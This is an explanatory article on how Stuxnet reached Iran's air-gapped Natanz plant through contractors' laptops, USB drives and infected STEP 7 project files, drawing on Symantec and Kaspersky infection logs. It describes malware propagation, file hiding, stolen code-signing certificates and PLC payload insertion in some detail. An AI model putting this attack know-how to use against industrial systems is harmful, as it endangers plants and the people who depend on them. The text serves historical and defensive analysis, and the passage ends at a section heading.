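# How Contractors and Maintenance Work Carried Stuxnet and Similar Attacks into Isolated Plants

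## Isolated plants and the outsiders who service them

Stuxnet was malicious software that attacked the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, in central Iran, from about 2007 until security researchers exposed it in 2010. It altered the programs of the small industrial computers that ran the plant's centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that separate uranium isotopes for reactors and weapons. Those computers had no connection to the internet. Kim Zetter, a journalist who wrote a history of the operation, told a US congressional hearing in July 2025 that this isolation made the plant hard to reach and that the attackers needed someone to physically bring the code in. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Fully Operational* (2026) prints her testimony.

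Published accounts differ on who carried the code in and whether that person knew about it, but they point to the same general route, through people with permission to enter and the laptops, drives and files they worked with. The way engineers run such a plant day to day helps explain why this route would be open even at a secret, guarded site.

### The layers of a control system

An industrial control system is the set of computers, networks and controllers that runs physical machinery. Its lowest level consists of sensors, which measure things like pressure or vibration, and the valves and motors that act on the physical process. The programmable logic controller, or PLC, is one level up. It is a small rugged computer that runs one program in an endless loop, reading the sensors and setting the valves and motors on each pass. The program treats a valve as a single bit at a known memory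 address, open or shut, and a pressure reading as a number at another address.

In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) reconstructed one such loop at Natanz from the attack code and Iranian television footage. A sensor measures the gas pressure in each group of centrifuges. If the pressure exceeds a set threshold, a small dedicated controller, linked to the main PLC, automatically opens an exhaust valve and releases gas until the reading drops back. Operators in the control room monitor the process on screens. The software behind them reads its values from the controller's memory and has no separate connection to the equipment, so any false values in memory also appear on the screens.

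A PLC has no screen or keyboard, so engineers write its program on an engineering workstation, an ordinary Windows computer that runs the controller maker's software. The workstation is very often a laptop. Langner explains that many controllers are not on any network, so an engineer can configure them only by plugging in a cable at the cabinet. Symantec, the American security firm that published a technical dossier on Stuxnet in February 2011, also reports that engineers often program PLCs from Windows machines that have no link to the internet or even to the plant's internal network.

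Siemens, the German company that made the controllers at Natanz, supplies a package called STEP 7 for this work. STEP 7 keeps everything about a controller in a project, including the program, the hardware configuration and a table of labels for every device that the controller reads or drives. The project is a folder of files, which engineers often zip into one archive. *Stuxnet 0.5*, an analysis by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues of the oldest known version of the malware, gives PV-A21-8-160 as an example of the labels that the code looked for. It would mean a valve in module A21, in the eighth cascade, on centrifuge 160. A project is therefore also a fairly complete map of the plant. It could also carry hidden code that ran when an engineer opened it.

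The same applies well beyond centrifuges. Zetter's testimony says PLCs and similar devices also operate equipment such as prison doors, traffic lights, lifting bridges and milk pasteurisation systems. NIST, the US standards institute, groups industrial control systems with building automation and physical access control.

### What an air gap separates

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and outside networks. In *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, Josefowitz (2022) discussed with other drafters of network-security rules a definition in which the two systems have no physical connection (one proposal added "or wirelessly") and data passes between them "only manually, under human control". A person can therefore still carry data across an air gap.

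An air gap still hinders attackers and deters the less patient ones. A remote attacker cannot log in to explore and experiment, or control the malware once it has arrived. Symantec inferred that Stuxnet's main target computer would probably have no outbound connection, so the attackers had to build every function needed for the sabotage into the malware before releasing it. To do that, they had to learn the plant's layout in advance and test the malware on a copy of it, at great expense.

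An air gap does not stop anything carried in by hand. A firewall inspects network traffic, but a technician's laptop plugged directly into a controller sends none through it. Connected computers can download their own updates, but, as the trade publication TechTarget notes, administrators of air-gapped systems have to download updates and patches elsewhere and install them manually, so each update is another item carried in by hand. An operator could refuse all updates, but the machines would stay as vulnerable as on the day they were installed, and there would still be other reasons to let people in.

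### Why an isolated plant admits outsiders

Outside contractors start work at a plant before it begins operating. Somebody has to commission the new control system, which means mounting the controllers, loading the first programs and checking that the valve labelled 160 is the one on centrifuge 160. The firm that designed the system usually does this. Later, the program has to change when the operator changes the process, and parts that fail need replacing. A replacement controller arrives from outside with its own firmware (the low-level software stored in the device), and somebody has to load the plant's program onto it before it is useful. The plant's own staff may not be allowed to work on equipment under warranty.

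A plant could in principle hire people to do all of this work, and some do much of it themselves, but the work is specialised and occasional. A control system may stay in service for decades, and a plant that commissions one every fifteen years has little reason to employ people who are good at commissioning. The engineers who wrote the original program are still the ones who understand it, but they work for a contractor and have moved on to other customers. Langner, who advised industrial firms on control-system security, thought that nearly every industrial or military site using such systems at any scale depends on a network of contractors, many of them excellent at a narrow engineering task and poor at computer security. He offers no count to support this judgement, but it fits how firms sell and maintain this equipment.

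An everyday job shows how much moves in and out. Behpajooh, an engineering firm in the Iranian city of Esfahan, advertised that it had installed Siemens S7-400 controllers and the STEP 7 software at a steel plant there, according to Zetter, in *An Unprecedented Look at Stuxnet, the World's First Digital Weapon*, an extract from her 2014 book. Suppose (the details here are invented) that the steel plant wants one furnace to cool more slowly:

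1. At the contractor's office an engineer opens the plant's STEP 7 project on her laptop, rewrites a few blocks of the program and tries them on a spare controller.
2. She zips the project, copies it to a flash drive as a backup, and drives to the plant with both.
3. A guard finds her name on the work order. An electrician on the staff walks her to the control cabinet.
4. She plugs the laptop into the controller, loads the new blocks and watches the furnace go through a cycle. A timer turns out to be too short, so she corrects the program on the spot.
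5. She leaves a copy of the final project on the plant's own engineering workstation and takes another back to the office.

By evening the project has passed through at least three computers belonging to two organisations, without anyone breaking a rule. Next week the laptop goes to a different customer. Engineers did move files by hand. Zetter found a July 2009 post on a Siemens user forum in which an engineer at Neda, another Iranian automation firm, mentioned routinely moving files between his company's PCs by flash drive, CD and DVD.

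### Natanz and Stuxnet

Natanz enriched uranium by spinning a uranium gas in centrifuges at very high speed. During the period of the attack, nearly all the centrifuges were IR-1s, a model based on a European design from around 1970 that the Pakistani nuclear trafficker A. Q. Khan had stolen. Iran piped 164 centrifuges together into a cascade of fifteen stages, each passing slightly richer gas to the next. By late 2007 it was setting up and operating a first module of eighteen cascades, about 2,952 centrifuges, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013).

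The IR-1 centrifuge broke often. Iran coped by building centrifuges faster than they failed and fitting each one with three shut-off valves. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, the valves cut it off from the cascade, and a maintenance engineer could replace it while the others kept running. Langner points to a press photograph of President Ahmadinejad's visit in 2008, in which a control-room screen that nobody had thought worth hiding shows two centrifuges as grey dots, meaning they were isolated. By contrast, he notes, a cascade of similar design at Urenco, the European enrichment company, had no such valves and very little instrumentation. Natanz needed elaborate controls to keep its poor centrifuges running, and engineers to maintain those controls.

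The main controllers were two Siemens models. Each S7-417 operated the shut-off valves and read the pressure sensors for up to six cascades, while a smaller S7-315 set the speed of the 164 motors in a single cascade. Langner deduced both models from the attack code. Neither appears in the footage, and according to his information, Iran hid them even from international inspectors.

The plant was also still growing. Zetter gives about 5,400 installed centrifuges at the end of February 2009 and 7,052 by June, an increase of roughly ten cascades in four months. If each cascade had its own speed controller, as the attack code implies, someone had to load and test about ten controllers in that time. Outside firms may have done some of this work, but how much is uncertain. Several Iranian companies had the right experience with Siemens equipment, and the attackers infected computers at five companies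 that Zetter believes had some connection with the nuclear programme.

VirusBlokAda, a little-known antivirus firm in Belarus, discovered Stuxnet while investigating why computers in Iran kept crashing, and reported it on 17 June 2010. By the end of September, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, some 60 per cent of them in Iran. That figure is probably low, because Symantec could see only machines able to contact the attackers' servers. Zetter referred to millions in her testimony but gave no count to support that. Researchers later identified an older version, numbered 0.5, which an unknown person had submitted to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007. For years no antivirus company understood what it was. The attackers compiled a redesigned version on 22 June 2009 and two more in March and April 2010. Version 0.5 interfered with the centrifuge valves, and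 the later versions interfered with rotor speed.

Press reports have attributed the operation to the United States and Israel, and a book review published by the Council on Foreign Relations does so without qualification. Neither state has officially claimed it. The best-known account is David Sanger's in the *New York Times* of June 2012. Langner thought senior officials' readiness to talk to Sanger about a secret programme looked much like taking credit. That is strong evidence but not an admission, and the officials had an interest in how the story was told.

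### Three kinds of carrier

If someone carried the code into the plant, it matters a great deal whether that person knew it was harmful. A knowing agent may be an employee whom a foreign service has recruited, or an outsider who has taken a technician's job as cover. An unwitting technician does her normal work with a laptop or drive that someone else has infected. An infected file or machine can also arrive without either, as when a contractor emails a project archive or a supplier ships a device that someone has tampered with.

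A single delivery can involve both a knowing agent and an unwitting technician (an agent might leave an infected drive on a technician's desk), but the two call for different defences. Background checks and supervision address the risk of a knowing agent. They do almost nothing about an unwitting technician, who is loyal and would pass any test of loyalty. Her laptop and drive need checking, but a scan helps only if the scanner can recognise the malware, and no product could recognise Stuxnet 0.5.

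Accounts differ on who carried Stuxnet into the plant. Symantec suggested that the attackers may have infected a "willing or unknowing third party, such as a contractor", or used an insider, but labelled this scenario speculation. Zetter describes employees of outside companies as unwitting carriers of the 2009 version. In her 2025 testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security, she refers to an insider who delivered the code surreptitiously, which sounds much more like a knowing agent. Both could be right, since the versions spread differently and the attackers may well have used different means to get them inside. Langner firmly believed that the carriers were unwitting. In his view, the security profession had worried for years about malicious insiders and entirely overlooked honest ones who help to deploy a weapon without knowing it.

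Infected project files are a separate concern partly because they can last for years. ICS-CERT's *Primary Stuxnet Advisory*, from the US government's emergency team for industrial control systems, listed STEP 7 project files alongside infected USB devices among the known ways that Stuxnet spread. Version 0.5 was programmed to stop spreading on 4 July 2009, but years later Symantec was still detecting a small number of dormant copies around the world in project files that engineers had kept.

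## What the infection records show about five Iranian companies

In the versions of Stuxnet that the attackers released in 2009 and 2010, each copy carried a list of the computers it had passed through, so anyone who recovered a copy could trace it back to the first machine. Researchers at two antivirus firms traced thousands of copies to five organisations in Iran, at least four of them contractors that build and program industrial control systems. These lists are the best evidence that the attackers went through contractors, although none of the published ones includes a computer at Natanz.

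### How Stuxnet recorded its path

Stuxnet kept its settings in a block of data inside its program file. Symantec found that each time Stuxnet infected a computer, it added an entry to this block recording the Windows version, the time, and the computer's name and domain. A domain is a group of computers that an organisation manages together, and it often bears the organisation's name. The 2010 versions also recorded the computer's IP addresses, and an entry could include the path of a STEP 7 project file that Stuxnet had infected. The block started at 744 bytes and grew as Stuxnet spread from machine to machine.

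Suppose Stuxnet spreads from computer A to computer B, and from B to both C and D. A copy recovered from C lists A, B and C, and one from D lists A, B and D. An analyst with both copies can tell that four computers were infected and that B infected two of them. But the copy from C doesn't list any computers that C went on to infect, and if nobody recovers a copy from D or from a computer infected through D, D will be missing from the reconstruction.

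The attackers likely had Stuxnet record its infections partly to learn whether it had reached its target, as *Stuxnet software worm hit 5 industrial facilities in Iran*, a 2011 *New York Times* report in the *Star-Advertiser*, suggests. Stuxnet also sent each infected computer's name and domain to the attackers' servers whenever it could get online.

By February 2011 Symantec had 3,280 distinct samples, some of them from its competitors ESET, F-Secure, Kaspersky, Microsoft, McAfee and Trend. The samples listed about 12,000 infections in 1,800 domains, an average of fewer than seven computers per domain. These lists cover about an eighth of the 100,000 infected computers in Symantec's earlier, incomplete count. All 12,000 infections traced back to ten initial infections at five organisations.

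### Three waves

Symantec did not publish the five companies' domain names, citing its privacy policy, and told the *New York Times* only that all five companies were involved in industrial processing. Kaspersky's *Stuxnet* published the names in November 2014. Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus firm, had spent two years building its own collection of more than 2,000 Stuxnet files. The table below combines Symantec's times with Kaspersky's names and keeps the letters Symantec used in place of names. The compile time, recorded in the program file, is when the attackers turned their source code into a finished program.

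| Wave | Organisation | Compiled | Initial infection | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Foolad Technic (A) | 22 June 2009, 16:31 | 23 June 2009, 04:40 | 12 hours |
| 1 | Behpajooh (B) | 22 June 2009, 16:31 | 28 June 2009, 23:18 | 6 days 6 hours |
| 1 | Neda (C) | 22 June 2009, 16:31 | 7 July 2009, 05:09 | 14 days 12 hours |
| 1 | Control-Gostar Jahed (D) | 22 June 2009, 16:31 | 19 July 2009, 09:27 | 26 days 16 hours |
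| 2 | Behpajooh (B) | 1 March 2010, 05:52 | 23 March 2010, 06:06 | 22 days |
| 3 | Foolad Technic (A) | 14 April 2010, 10:56 | 26 April 2010, 09:37 | 11 days 22 hours |
| 3 | Kala or Kalaye Electric (E) | 14 April 2010, 10:56 | 11 May 2010, 06:36 | 26 days 19 hours |
| 3 | Kala or Kalaye Electric (E) | 14 April 2010, 10:56 | 11 May 2010, 11:45 | 27 days |
| 3 | Kala or Kalaye Electric (E) | 14 April 2010, 10:56 | 11 May 2010, 11:46 | 27 days |
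| 3 | Behpajooh (B) | 14 April 2010, 10:56 | 13 May 2010, 05:02 | 28 days 18 hours |

Each wave used a new version of the code. The delay between compiling and infection averaged 19 days. Symantec thought a fourth version probably existed, but nobody has recovered it.

The attackers returned to the same firms. Foolad Technic received two of the three versions, both on the same computer, and Behpajooh received all three. A worm released at random would be very unlikely to start repeatedly at the same few engineering firms, so the pattern is good evidence that somebody chose them.

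### Who the five were

The June 2009 version of Stuxnet logged no IP addresses, so Kaspersky had to identify the companies infected in that wave from the names they had given their computers and networks. Some names clearly pointed to a particular company and others gave little indication, so Kaspersky is more confident about some identifications than others.

The first infected computer was named KASPERSKY, in a domain called ISIE. Kaspersky's researchers guessed that somebody had named a server after the antivirus product running on it. They considered the Iranian Society of Industrial Engineers and a Russian company before identifying the owner "with a high degree of certainty" as Foolad Technic Engineering, but did not explain how they reached that conclusion. Foolad Technic is based in Esfahan, has more than 300 employees, and builds automation systems for Iranian industry, mostly steel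 and power. It advertised a service on its website for connecting a plant's Siemens controller to a remote site over the internet. Kaspersky thought the attackers saw the firm both as a short path to their target and as a valuable source of data on Iranian industry.

Behpajooh was much easier to identify because the domain was called "behpajooh". It too is an Esfahan firm that develops industrial automation. Kaspersky also found a 2006 article in the *Khaleej Times*, a Dubai newspaper, about a Dubai company accused of smuggling bomb components into Iran. The article named the recipient as "Bejpajooh Inc" of Esfahan. This is probably the same firm with its name misprinted, in which case Western intelligence services had reason to know of it years before Stuxnet.

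Kaspersky also had no doubt that Neda Industrial Group was one of the infected companies. The infected machine, "applserver", was in a domain called NEDA, and Neda was a well-known automation company, founded in the mid-1980s, that served power plants, cement works and the oil and gas industry. It was on a US sanctions list over alleged exports to Iran with potential military uses. The machine was infected on 7 July 2009, the same month as the Neda engineer's forum post about flash drives.

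Kaspersky linked one set of infection records to Control-Gostar Jahed from the letters CGJ and a server named SRV1. After searching the web and social networks, it was "practically confident" of the match. The firm designed, programmed, commissioned and upgraded control systems, and aimed to have Iranians do the country's industrial automation work. It had about 30 full-time staff in its Tehran office and more than 50 people in its workshop. It was not on any sanctions list. Kaspersky supposed that the firm's links with large oil, metal and energy companies had attracted the attackers.

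The two antivirus firms disagree about when Stuxnet reached Control-Gostar Jahed. Kaspersky gives 7 July 2009, the same day as Neda. Symantec gives 19 July, with a time to the second and a delay between compilation and infection that matches the date. Kaspersky may have had a sample from a different machine, or may have repeated Neda's date by mistake. Symantec's date seems slightly more reliable. Infections on the same day would suggest that the attackers released the code at Neda and Control-Gostar Jahed in a single action, but Symantec's date gives no sign of that.

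The fifth identification is the weakest. The three infected machines were called KALASERVER, ANTIVIRUSPC and NAMADSERVER. Kaspersky suggested two possible companies, Kala Naft and Kalaye Electric, both under sanctions and connected to the nuclear programme. It thought Kalaye Electric more probable but said it did not know which was right. Kalaye Electric was the main manufacturer of the IR-1 centrifuge and, from 1995, the main site for developing and testing it. The name means "electric goods", and Iran kept it after the state's atomic energy organisation bought the company, which helped disguise the work there.

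Kaspersky preferred Kalaye Electric largely because it would have been an ideal target for anyone who wanted to wreck centrifuges. That is a reasonable way to choose between two candidates, but it makes the identification poor evidence of what the attackers wanted, because it assumes they were after centrifuges. Two accounts soon left out the uncertainty. Kaspersky's *Stuxnet Patient Zero* (2014), the company's press statement of the same day, describes the fifth organisation without qualification as a producer of uranium centrifuges, and TechCentral.ie's *Five Iranian industrial automation companies were first Stuxnet victims* (2014) names Kalaye Electric without mentioning the alternative.

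The logs first show Stuxnet at Kalaye Electric in May 2010, which also weighs against the idea that it entered Natanz through that company. According to the *New York Times* report, inspectors had already found almost 1,000 centrifuges out of service in late 2009. If Stuxnet caused that, it got in another way. Kaspersky was surprised that Kalaye Electric was missing from the 2009 wave.

The four contractors infected in 2009 are therefore more important. *Stuxnet Worm Infected High-Profile Targets Before Hitting Iran Nukes* (Goodin, 2014) reports the claim in Zetter's book that these four did contract work at Natanz and that the attackers probably chose them for their access. Kaspersky's research shows that the four firms did the right kind of work, with some of the right equipment, for large Iranian customers. It does not show that any of them had a contract at Natanz, so that part of the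 claim depends on Zetter's reporting.

### Contractors' files as plans of the plant

A contractor could be worth infecting even if none of its staff ever went near the target. Kaspersky points out that Foolad Technic must have had drawings and plans for many of Iran's largest industrial sites on its network, and that Stuxnet collected information about the STEP 7 projects it found. Kaspersky uses this to explain why, in the logs it had, the Neda infection never spread beyond the company. The attackers may have wanted only information from Neda and never meant the infection to spread further.

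Symantec's analysis of the messages that Stuxnet sent to its servers suggests a more modest kind of theft. A message contained the computer's name, domain, Windows version and IP addresses, a flag for whether Siemens software was installed, and the path of a STEP 7 project file. The path might reveal that a laptop held a particular customer's project, but it would not reveal the program or the list of valves. But the attackers could send further code to any infected computer that was online, and that code could have copied whole projects. Whether they did so at these five companies is unknown.

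The attackers certainly had detailed plans of the plant before the infections of 2009 and 2010, so those infections cannot have been the original source of the plans. Stuxnet 0.5 was in circulation by November 2007, nineteen months before the first infection in the table, and it already contained a close description of the plant. McDonald and colleagues found that it looked for equipment in modules numbered A21 to A28, with up to eighteen cascades in a module and 163 or 164 centrifuge valves in each cascade. It also contained the maximum number of centrifuges for each of the fifteen stages, from two at one end to 24 in the tenth stage.

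The design documents could still have come from a contractor, through an earlier theft that left no trace in these logs. Symantec suggested that an insider might have stolen them, or that an early version of Stuxnet or another malicious program might have retrieved them.

Version 0.5 suggests that the attackers' knowledge had gaps, because its code accepted three ways of numbering a centrifuge: by stage and position, by a single number within the cascade, or by a number and a letter that divided each stage into groups of four. An attacker with the final project file would have needed only one. The attackers may have worked from documents that disagreed, or from general knowledge of how the engineers labelled things, or they may have expected the labels to change. In any of these cases, they would have had a reason to go back to contractors' computers later, especially in 2009, when Iran was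 adding cascades quickly.

### From Behpajooh to the rest of the world

The best-documented chain starts on 23 March 2010, when the second version infected a computer on Behpajooh's network. By then the log included IP addresses, and this computer's address changed on 29 March. Kaspersky took this as an indirect sign that the computer was a laptop that only occasionally joined the office network.

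On 24 April the code moved from Behpajooh to a computer in a domain called MSCCO. Kaspersky concluded that the name most likely referred to Mobarakeh Steel Company, Iran's largest steelmaker, which is near Esfahan. It is unclear whether this was the steel plant in Behpajooh's advertisement, but a contractor and a large local steelworks would have had many reasons to exchange files or visits. The log does not show what they exchanged that day.

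Mobarakeh ran a very large number of computers and dealt with dozens of other enterprises. Kaspersky thinks this is why Stuxnet spread to thousands of systems within two or three months. By July 2010 this branch of the infection had reached companies in Russia and Belarus.

The version released in March 2010 accounts for 69 per cent of the infections that Symantec traced. That version had only one initial infection, so more than 8,000 of the 12,000 traced infections go back to a single computer at Behpajooh, quite possibly an engineer's laptop.

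The other two infections at Behpajooh spread far less, which is harder to explain. The June 2009 version had fewer ways of spreading, and Symantec recovered few samples of it. But the April 2010 version was almost identical to the March one, entered the same company on 13 May, and hardly spread. Symantec suggested that the March infection may have begun in a part of the company with laxer security, or that the sample may be too small to trust. Kaspersky's explanation, the early jump to a huge steelworks, is compatible with the first suggestion. The March version had also been spreading for twelve weeks when VirusBlokAda reported Stuxnet on 17 June, while the April version had been at Behpajooh for only five.

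This chain suggests that Stuxnet spread into Natanz from outside. A popular earlier story, recalled in Dark Reading's *Stuxnet Patient Zero Attack Targets Revealed*, held that the world learned of Stuxnet because a coding error let it leak out of the plant. In 2014, Symantec researcher Liam O Murchu told reporters, as quoted by TechCentral.ie, that every sample his firm had seen originated outside Natanz. He called this technical proof that Stuxnet "did not escape from Natanz" but had spread into it. Grooten (2014) drew the same conclusion in *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets* and attributed most of the spread to Behpajooh.

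The logs strongly support O Murchu's claim about the origin. Stuxnet began at the contractors, and the jump from Behpajooh to Mobarakeh explains the epidemic without anyone carrying the code out of an enrichment plant. The logs give weaker support to the rest of his claim. A copy could in principle have gone from a contractor into Natanz and out again on another drive, and its list of infections would still start with the contractor. Saying that the code "spread into" Natanz also adds a step that none of the published chains includes.

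### How the code reached the first computers

Kaspersky and Symantec also differ on how Stuxnet got onto the first computers. In 2011 Symantec's researchers thought the attackers had begun with either an infected email or a USB drive. In 2014 Kaspersky argued that the speed of the Foolad Technic infection "almost completely rules out" USB in that case. The attackers compiled the program on the afternoon of 22 June 2009, and it was running in Iran about twelve hours later. Kaspersky thought this was too soon for a drive to have got from the attackers to the company. Its press statement is slightly milder, calling it reasonable to assume that the attackers used some other technique.

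The twelve-hour gap between compiling and infection depends on two clocks, one on the attackers' computer and one at Foolad Technic. Symantec warns that any of the times could be wrong because of time zones or badly set clocks. Windows programs normally record their compile time in Greenwich time. If the infection was logged in Tehran time, which was four and a half hours ahead that summer, the true gap would be under eight hours.

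The other entries in the table suggest that it was not. If the times are Tehran time, five of the ten infections took place between 4:40 and 6:40 a.m., when few engineers are at work. If they are Greenwich time, nine of the ten took place between about 9:10 a.m. and 4:20 p.m. in Iran, which looks like an ordinary working day. Ten entries are not many, and one clock could still have been off by days, but the twelve-hour figure is probably about right.

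Even so, Kaspersky's conclusion goes too far. Twelve hours makes it very unlikely that somebody flew a freshly loaded USB drive from another country to Esfahan, but the attackers could have sent the file over the internet to a person already in the city, who copied it to a drive and plugged it in the next morning. They could also have emailed it to an employee, or already had remote access to the company's network from an earlier break-in. The timing does not help to choose between these three routes.

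At the fifth organisation, by contrast, Symantec states that the same infected USB drive was plugged into three computers, though it does not give its grounds. Kaspersky examined the same three infections, which all happened on one day, and thought it very unlikely that they began with an employee opening an email attachment. Three infections fit a USB drive well, because Stuxnet deleted itself from a drive after the third infection. The timing fits less well, because the second and third computers logged their infections only seventeen seconds apart, which is fast for one person moving one drive unless the computers were side by side or their clocks disagreed.

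The attackers may have used different methods at different companies. The remaining delays, from six days to four weeks, were long enough for almost any method, including carrying a drive in from abroad.

### Who is missing from the logs

The claim that Stuxnet spread from the contractors into Natanz is an inference. Kaspersky's press statement says that the attackers apparently expected these companies to exchange data with clients such as enrichment plants, and that the outcome suggests they were right. Langner, quoted in Schneier's *More on Stuxnet*, is more definite. He says that the attackers infected contractors' mobile devices and USB sticks because the contractors would sooner or later carry them into the plant. Both accounts fit what is known about the firms and how engineers service isolated equipment. The logs neither confirm nor contradict them, mainly because of how researchers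 got their samples.

Antivirus firms get most of their malware samples from customers' computers that can go online or from people who send in suspicious files. An engineering workstation at Natanz had no internet connection through which to send samples, and Iran had little reason to give foreign companies copies from its most sensitive nuclear site. A list that ended on such a machine would reach researchers only if the code later left the plant and infected a computer somewhere less secretive. Chains that ended inside the plant would settle the question, but they are the ones researchers were least likely to recover. Researchers would therefore expect to find no Natanz computer in the lists whether or not contractors carried the code in.

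The same problem affects the contractors' records. When Kaspersky says that Stuxnet never left Neda, it means that no recovered sample lists a computer outside Neda after one inside it. A technician could have taken the code from Neda to an isolated plant in July 2009 and the logs would look the same. Symantec says that the small clusters from June 2009 partly reflect how few samples of that version it recovered. It also found that most infection chains ran in a straight line with few branches, which it attributed chiefly to missing samples. The 2009 version, which matters most for any damage in late 2009, is among the most poorly recorded.

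Stuxnet 0.5 was not part of these waves, and McDonald and colleagues say that other versions existed but have never been found. The earliest computer in the table is therefore only the first known infection of the 2009 version, and the operation may have reached Natanz well before that by another path. Langner says no information is available on how many of the plant's controllers were infected, so the logs cannot be checked against that number.

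The logs also list only computers, not USB drives or the people who used them, so a log looks the same whether an unsuspecting engineer or a recruited agent carried Stuxnet from one machine to another. If an agent had started a separate copy directly on a computer inside Natanz, and that copy never left the plant, the logs researchers hold would not show it.

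## From a contractor's computer to the centrifuge controllers

No published log records Stuxnet's route into Natanz, so accounts of how it got from a contractor's computer to the centrifuge controllers, including the scenario that Symantec labelled speculation, rest mainly on the code, which analysts have studied in great detail. The code shows which steps Stuxnet could carry out and what someone had to do for each to happen, but not whether a particular engineer did it on a particular day.

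### The crossing

The route begins at an infected computer in a contractor's office, possibly one that has never run any Siemens software. The 2009 and 2010 versions of Stuxnet could spread to other computers in the office without anyone's help. They used shared folders, flaws in Windows printing and file sharing, and a fixed password built into the database behind WinCC, the Siemens software for operators' screens. Colleagues who share a printer and a project folder need their computers to accept connections from one another, which gave Stuxnet a way to spread. Symantec thought that Stuxnet probably spread through the local network first and depended on removable drives for the last step to the engineering workstation.

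Sooner or later an engineer would plug a USB drive into one of these computers to take files to the plant. Stuxnet then copied itself onto the drive and hid the copies, so that she saw only her own files. It skipped drives with fewer than three files, perhaps because a blank drive is less likely to be carried to another computer. On the next computer, the June 2009 version added a second, false "Open" command to a menu and relied on her using that menu to open the drive. From March 2010, Stuxnet could infect the computer as soon as she viewed the drive's contents.

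Later versions of Stuxnet could also enter an isolated plant inside a STEP 7 project file. On a computer with STEP 7, they added themselves to projects that somebody had used in the past three and a half years. They skipped the example projects that Siemens supplies, which engineers have little reason to send to a plant. When an engineer opened an infected project in STEP 7, the hidden code ran. Engineers could therefore spread it through ordinary work, such as emailing a zipped project to a colleague or opening last year's project to change a timer.

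Either way, Stuxnet reached an engineering workstation, where it replaced the software library that STEP 7 uses to exchange programs with a controller. Symantec counted 109 functions in the library. Stuxnet's version passed calls to 93 of them straight to the original and interfered with the other 16, including those that read, write and list the parts of a controller's program. STEP 7 therefore kept working normally.

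The engineer then connects her workstation to a controller for her work. In later versions of Stuxnet, a routine on the workstation checked every fifteen minutes for an S7-315 controller set up to run at least 33 frequency converters from two makers, Vacon in Finland and Fararo Paya in Tehran. A frequency converter is the power supply that sets a motor's speed. If the controller matched, Stuxnet added its own instructions at the start of the program loop. Version 0.5 looked for the larger S7-417 and examined the project again each time an engineer loaded a program.

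A controller runs on its own after the engineer unplugs her laptop, so the sabotage code stayed in place. Langner points out that an infected controller held only the payload, not the code for spreading, so it could not infect a clean laptop. This rules out one popular account of the leak, in which an engineer's laptop picked up the worm from a controller at Natanz and released it onto the internet.

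The plant's rules determine where in this sequence the malware crosses the air gap. If a contractor may bring her own laptop, an infected laptop carries the malware across the gap and loads it onto the controller in a single visit. If contractors must use the plant's own workstation, the malware has to cross on a drive or in a project file.

### How the versions spread

| | Version 0.5 | June 2009 | March and April 2010 |
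|---|---|---|---|
| Ways of spreading | STEP 7 project files only, on USB drives or by email | Project files, USB drives, local network | The same, but viewing a USB drive is enough |
| Microsoft flaws used | None | Several | Several, including one in Windows shortcuts |
| Active payload | Valves | Rotor speed | Rotor speed |
| Programmed end of spread | 4 July 2009 | 24 June 2012 | 24 June 2012 |

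The attackers compiled the June 2009 version twelve days before version 0.5 was due to stop, which looks like a planned handover. Version 0.5 exploited a flaw in Siemens' software. According to McDonald and colleagues, it infected the project archives on an infected computer's own disk and on any removable drive that somebody plugged in. It could spread only where engineers sent their projects. Later versions could also spread through the computers of people who had never opened STEP 7 but shared a network or drive with somebody who had.

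To spread more widely, Stuxnet used four Windows flaws that Microsoft had not yet fixed, two for reaching other computers and two for gaining full control of a computer. The security magazine *Hakin9* had published one of the four, the printing flaw, in April 2009, but Microsoft did not fix it until September 2010. Stuxnet also used an older flaw that Microsoft had already fixed, which would still work on any computer without the update.

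The attackers also stole signing certificates. A company uses a signing certificate to add a cryptographic signature to its software, and Windows treats a signed driver (a program that runs deep inside the operating system) as coming from that company. The June 2009 version of Stuxnet had no signed drivers. In January 2010 the attackers signed one with a certificate belonging to Realtek Semiconductor, and in July the antivirus firm ESET found another signed with a certificate belonging to JMicron Technology. Verisign revoked both certificates that month. Symantec noted that the two companies were close neighbours and suggested that someone may have entered their premises to steal the certificates, but this is a guess based on their locations.

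Infected computers on the same local network also compared version numbers, and older copies of Stuxnet replaced themselves with newer ones. An infected project file could also update a workstation that already had an earlier version. A single drive carrying a newer version could therefore update every infected computer on an isolated network, including machines it was never plugged into. Version 0.5 already had a simpler form of this update system.

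Updates might never arrive, though, and a workstation inside Natanz could not download a missing part. Each copy therefore carried the code it needed to spread, its tests for recognising the right plant and all its sabotage code in a main file of about 500 kilobytes, so anyone who obtained one copy had the whole program. The later versions also contained most of the old valve attack, disabled because a piece was missing, and Langner calls this the best evidence for identifying the target.

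Langner found nothing in Stuxnet that would let the attackers switch off its code on an infected controller. To remove that code, somebody at the plant would have had to reload the controllers from a clean computer.

Stuxnet limited its own spread. It deleted itself from a USB drive after three infections, and by default it infected new drives only during its first 21 days on a computer. But the limit of three applied to each drive, so the chain could continue through new drives. If a drive infects three computers, each of them infects one new drive, and the pattern repeats, the fifth round alone adds 243 computers. The limit slowed the spread and meant that an investigator might find nothing on an old drive from an engineer's bag. It could not keep the code inside one company, and it did not restrict spread over the local network.

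### Contractors as soft targets

Langner thinks contractors would sooner or later have carried infected devices into the plant, and he argues that this route was easier for the attackers than a direct one. A direct attack on Natanz would have had to get past firewalls, one-way data links and intrusion alarms. Contractors, whom he calls soft targets, had weaker security than the plant and could connect their laptops to its most important systems without any guard objecting. He considers this the obvious way to reach a well-defended site.

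Langner's argument fits the infection records of the five Iranian companies and could explain why Stuxnet's method of spreading changed. He suspects that by 2009 the attackers could no longer infect the computers of authorised staff directly, or that a different firm, which they could not reach, had installed the controllers for rotor speed. Code that spread by itself from one contractor to the next would solve either problem. It might also reach nuclear sites that the attackers did not know about.

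He probably overstates the contrast. He says an attacker had to install version 0.5 on a machine or hand it over on a USB stick, but McDonald and colleagues found that it copied itself into other projects. They also give a simpler reason for the change, that version 0.5 may not have achieved everything the attackers wanted. The soft-target argument explains well why contractors were worth infecting in 2009, but it is weaker evidence about 2007, for which nobody has published a list of infected companies.

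### Closing the valves

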